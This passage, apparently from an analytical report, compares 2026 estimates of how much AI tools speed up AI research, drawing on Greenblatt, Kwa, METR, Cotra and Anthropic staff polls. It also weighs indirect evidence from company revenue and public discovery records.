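|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1.55 | Greenblatt | Researcher uplift, as a rough guess |
| April | 4 | Anthropic's staff | Gain in productivity with Mythos Preview |
| July | 2.5 | Kwa | Researcher uplift from coding agents alone |
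| August | just below 2 | Anthropic's private report | Speed of research compared with no AI |
| September | at least 1.5 | Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of AI research |
| October | 12 | Anthropic's staff | How much faster they do their own work |
| October | about 2 | METR | Progress on well-specified tasks compared with 2024–25 |
| November | 10 | Cotra | Researcher uplift inferred from METR's result |

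Much of the spread comes from comparing different quantities. If the September figure refers to overall progress, Greenblatt's formula converts "at least 1.5" to an uplift of at least 2.8, and METR's doubling to an uplift of 5.3. The estimates from Greenblatt, Kwa, Anthropic and METR then form a fairly plausible rising series, from 1.55 in April to 5.3 in October. The methods are too different for the exact rate of increase to mean much.

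Uplift probably rose during the year, because the models improved. In METR's trial on a fixed research task, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If the same were true of all their work, an uplift of 1.5 with Opus 4.6 would become 2.7 with Fable 5. That task suited agents unusually well, so the average improvement was probably smaller.

Greenblatt had expected less change. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt forecast AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. By Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to an uplift between about 1.4 and 2.0, in line with his guess in April.

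Staff consistently gave higher figures than outsiders. The October polls were informal votes by emoji reaction on the company's Slack, and Brinsa notes that METR treated them as very loose evidence. Respondents were describing how much faster they did their own work with the best internal model, and that work would include any Cadillac tasks. In the spring, the staff's answer of four was 1.6 times Kwa's later estimate and 2.6 times Greenblatt's. If they exaggerated by the same factors in October, their answer of twelve would correspond to an uplift between 4.7 and 7.5. That range includes 5.3, the uplift needed to double progress before allowing for discoveries getting harder, but not Cotra's ten.

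The estimates also have overlapping sources. Kwa started from Anthropic's count of merged code, METR relied on the company's benchmark scores and redacted data, and Cotra's figure depends entirely on METR's. Cotra's ten is close to the staff's twelve, which is mildly encouraging, but neither number is reliable enough to confirm the other.

### Evidence from other companies and from public discoveries

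According to METR, no other company had offered an evaluator as much access as Anthropic did. The evidence on OpenAI comes mainly from the company's own figures on what its agents can do and how much its researchers use them. The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI uses to run coding models is strong evidence that its researchers find them useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models improve. Outsiders can follow Google DeepMind's progress mainly through its released models, and Anthropic's case shows that progress in released models can differ from progress in internal ones.

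Revenue is an indirect measure of progress, assuming customers pay more for more capable models. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even if no company grows faster, because a fast-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic tenfold.

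For example, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. The same effect can distort any trend that combines several AI companies, so Todd's figures don't show that OpenAI sped up.

Records of published discoveries can be studied without relying on confidential company data or staff opinion. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public time series for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. A rise would have different implications for AI research in each field. Finding more security flaws could simply mean that people had used existing models to search more software. More theorems would show that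 models had become useful to mathematicians. Algorithms are the closest to what AI companies work on, but the companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a public record could miss much of an acceleration.

METR's time horizons cover public models from many developers. In the November update, they grew about 1.2 times as fast as in METR's January estimate for the period since 2023. Part of the difference may come from the change to longer and harder tasks. Still, 1.2 is closer to the 1.4 that METR found for all developers' models than to the 1.9 it found for Anthropic's alone.
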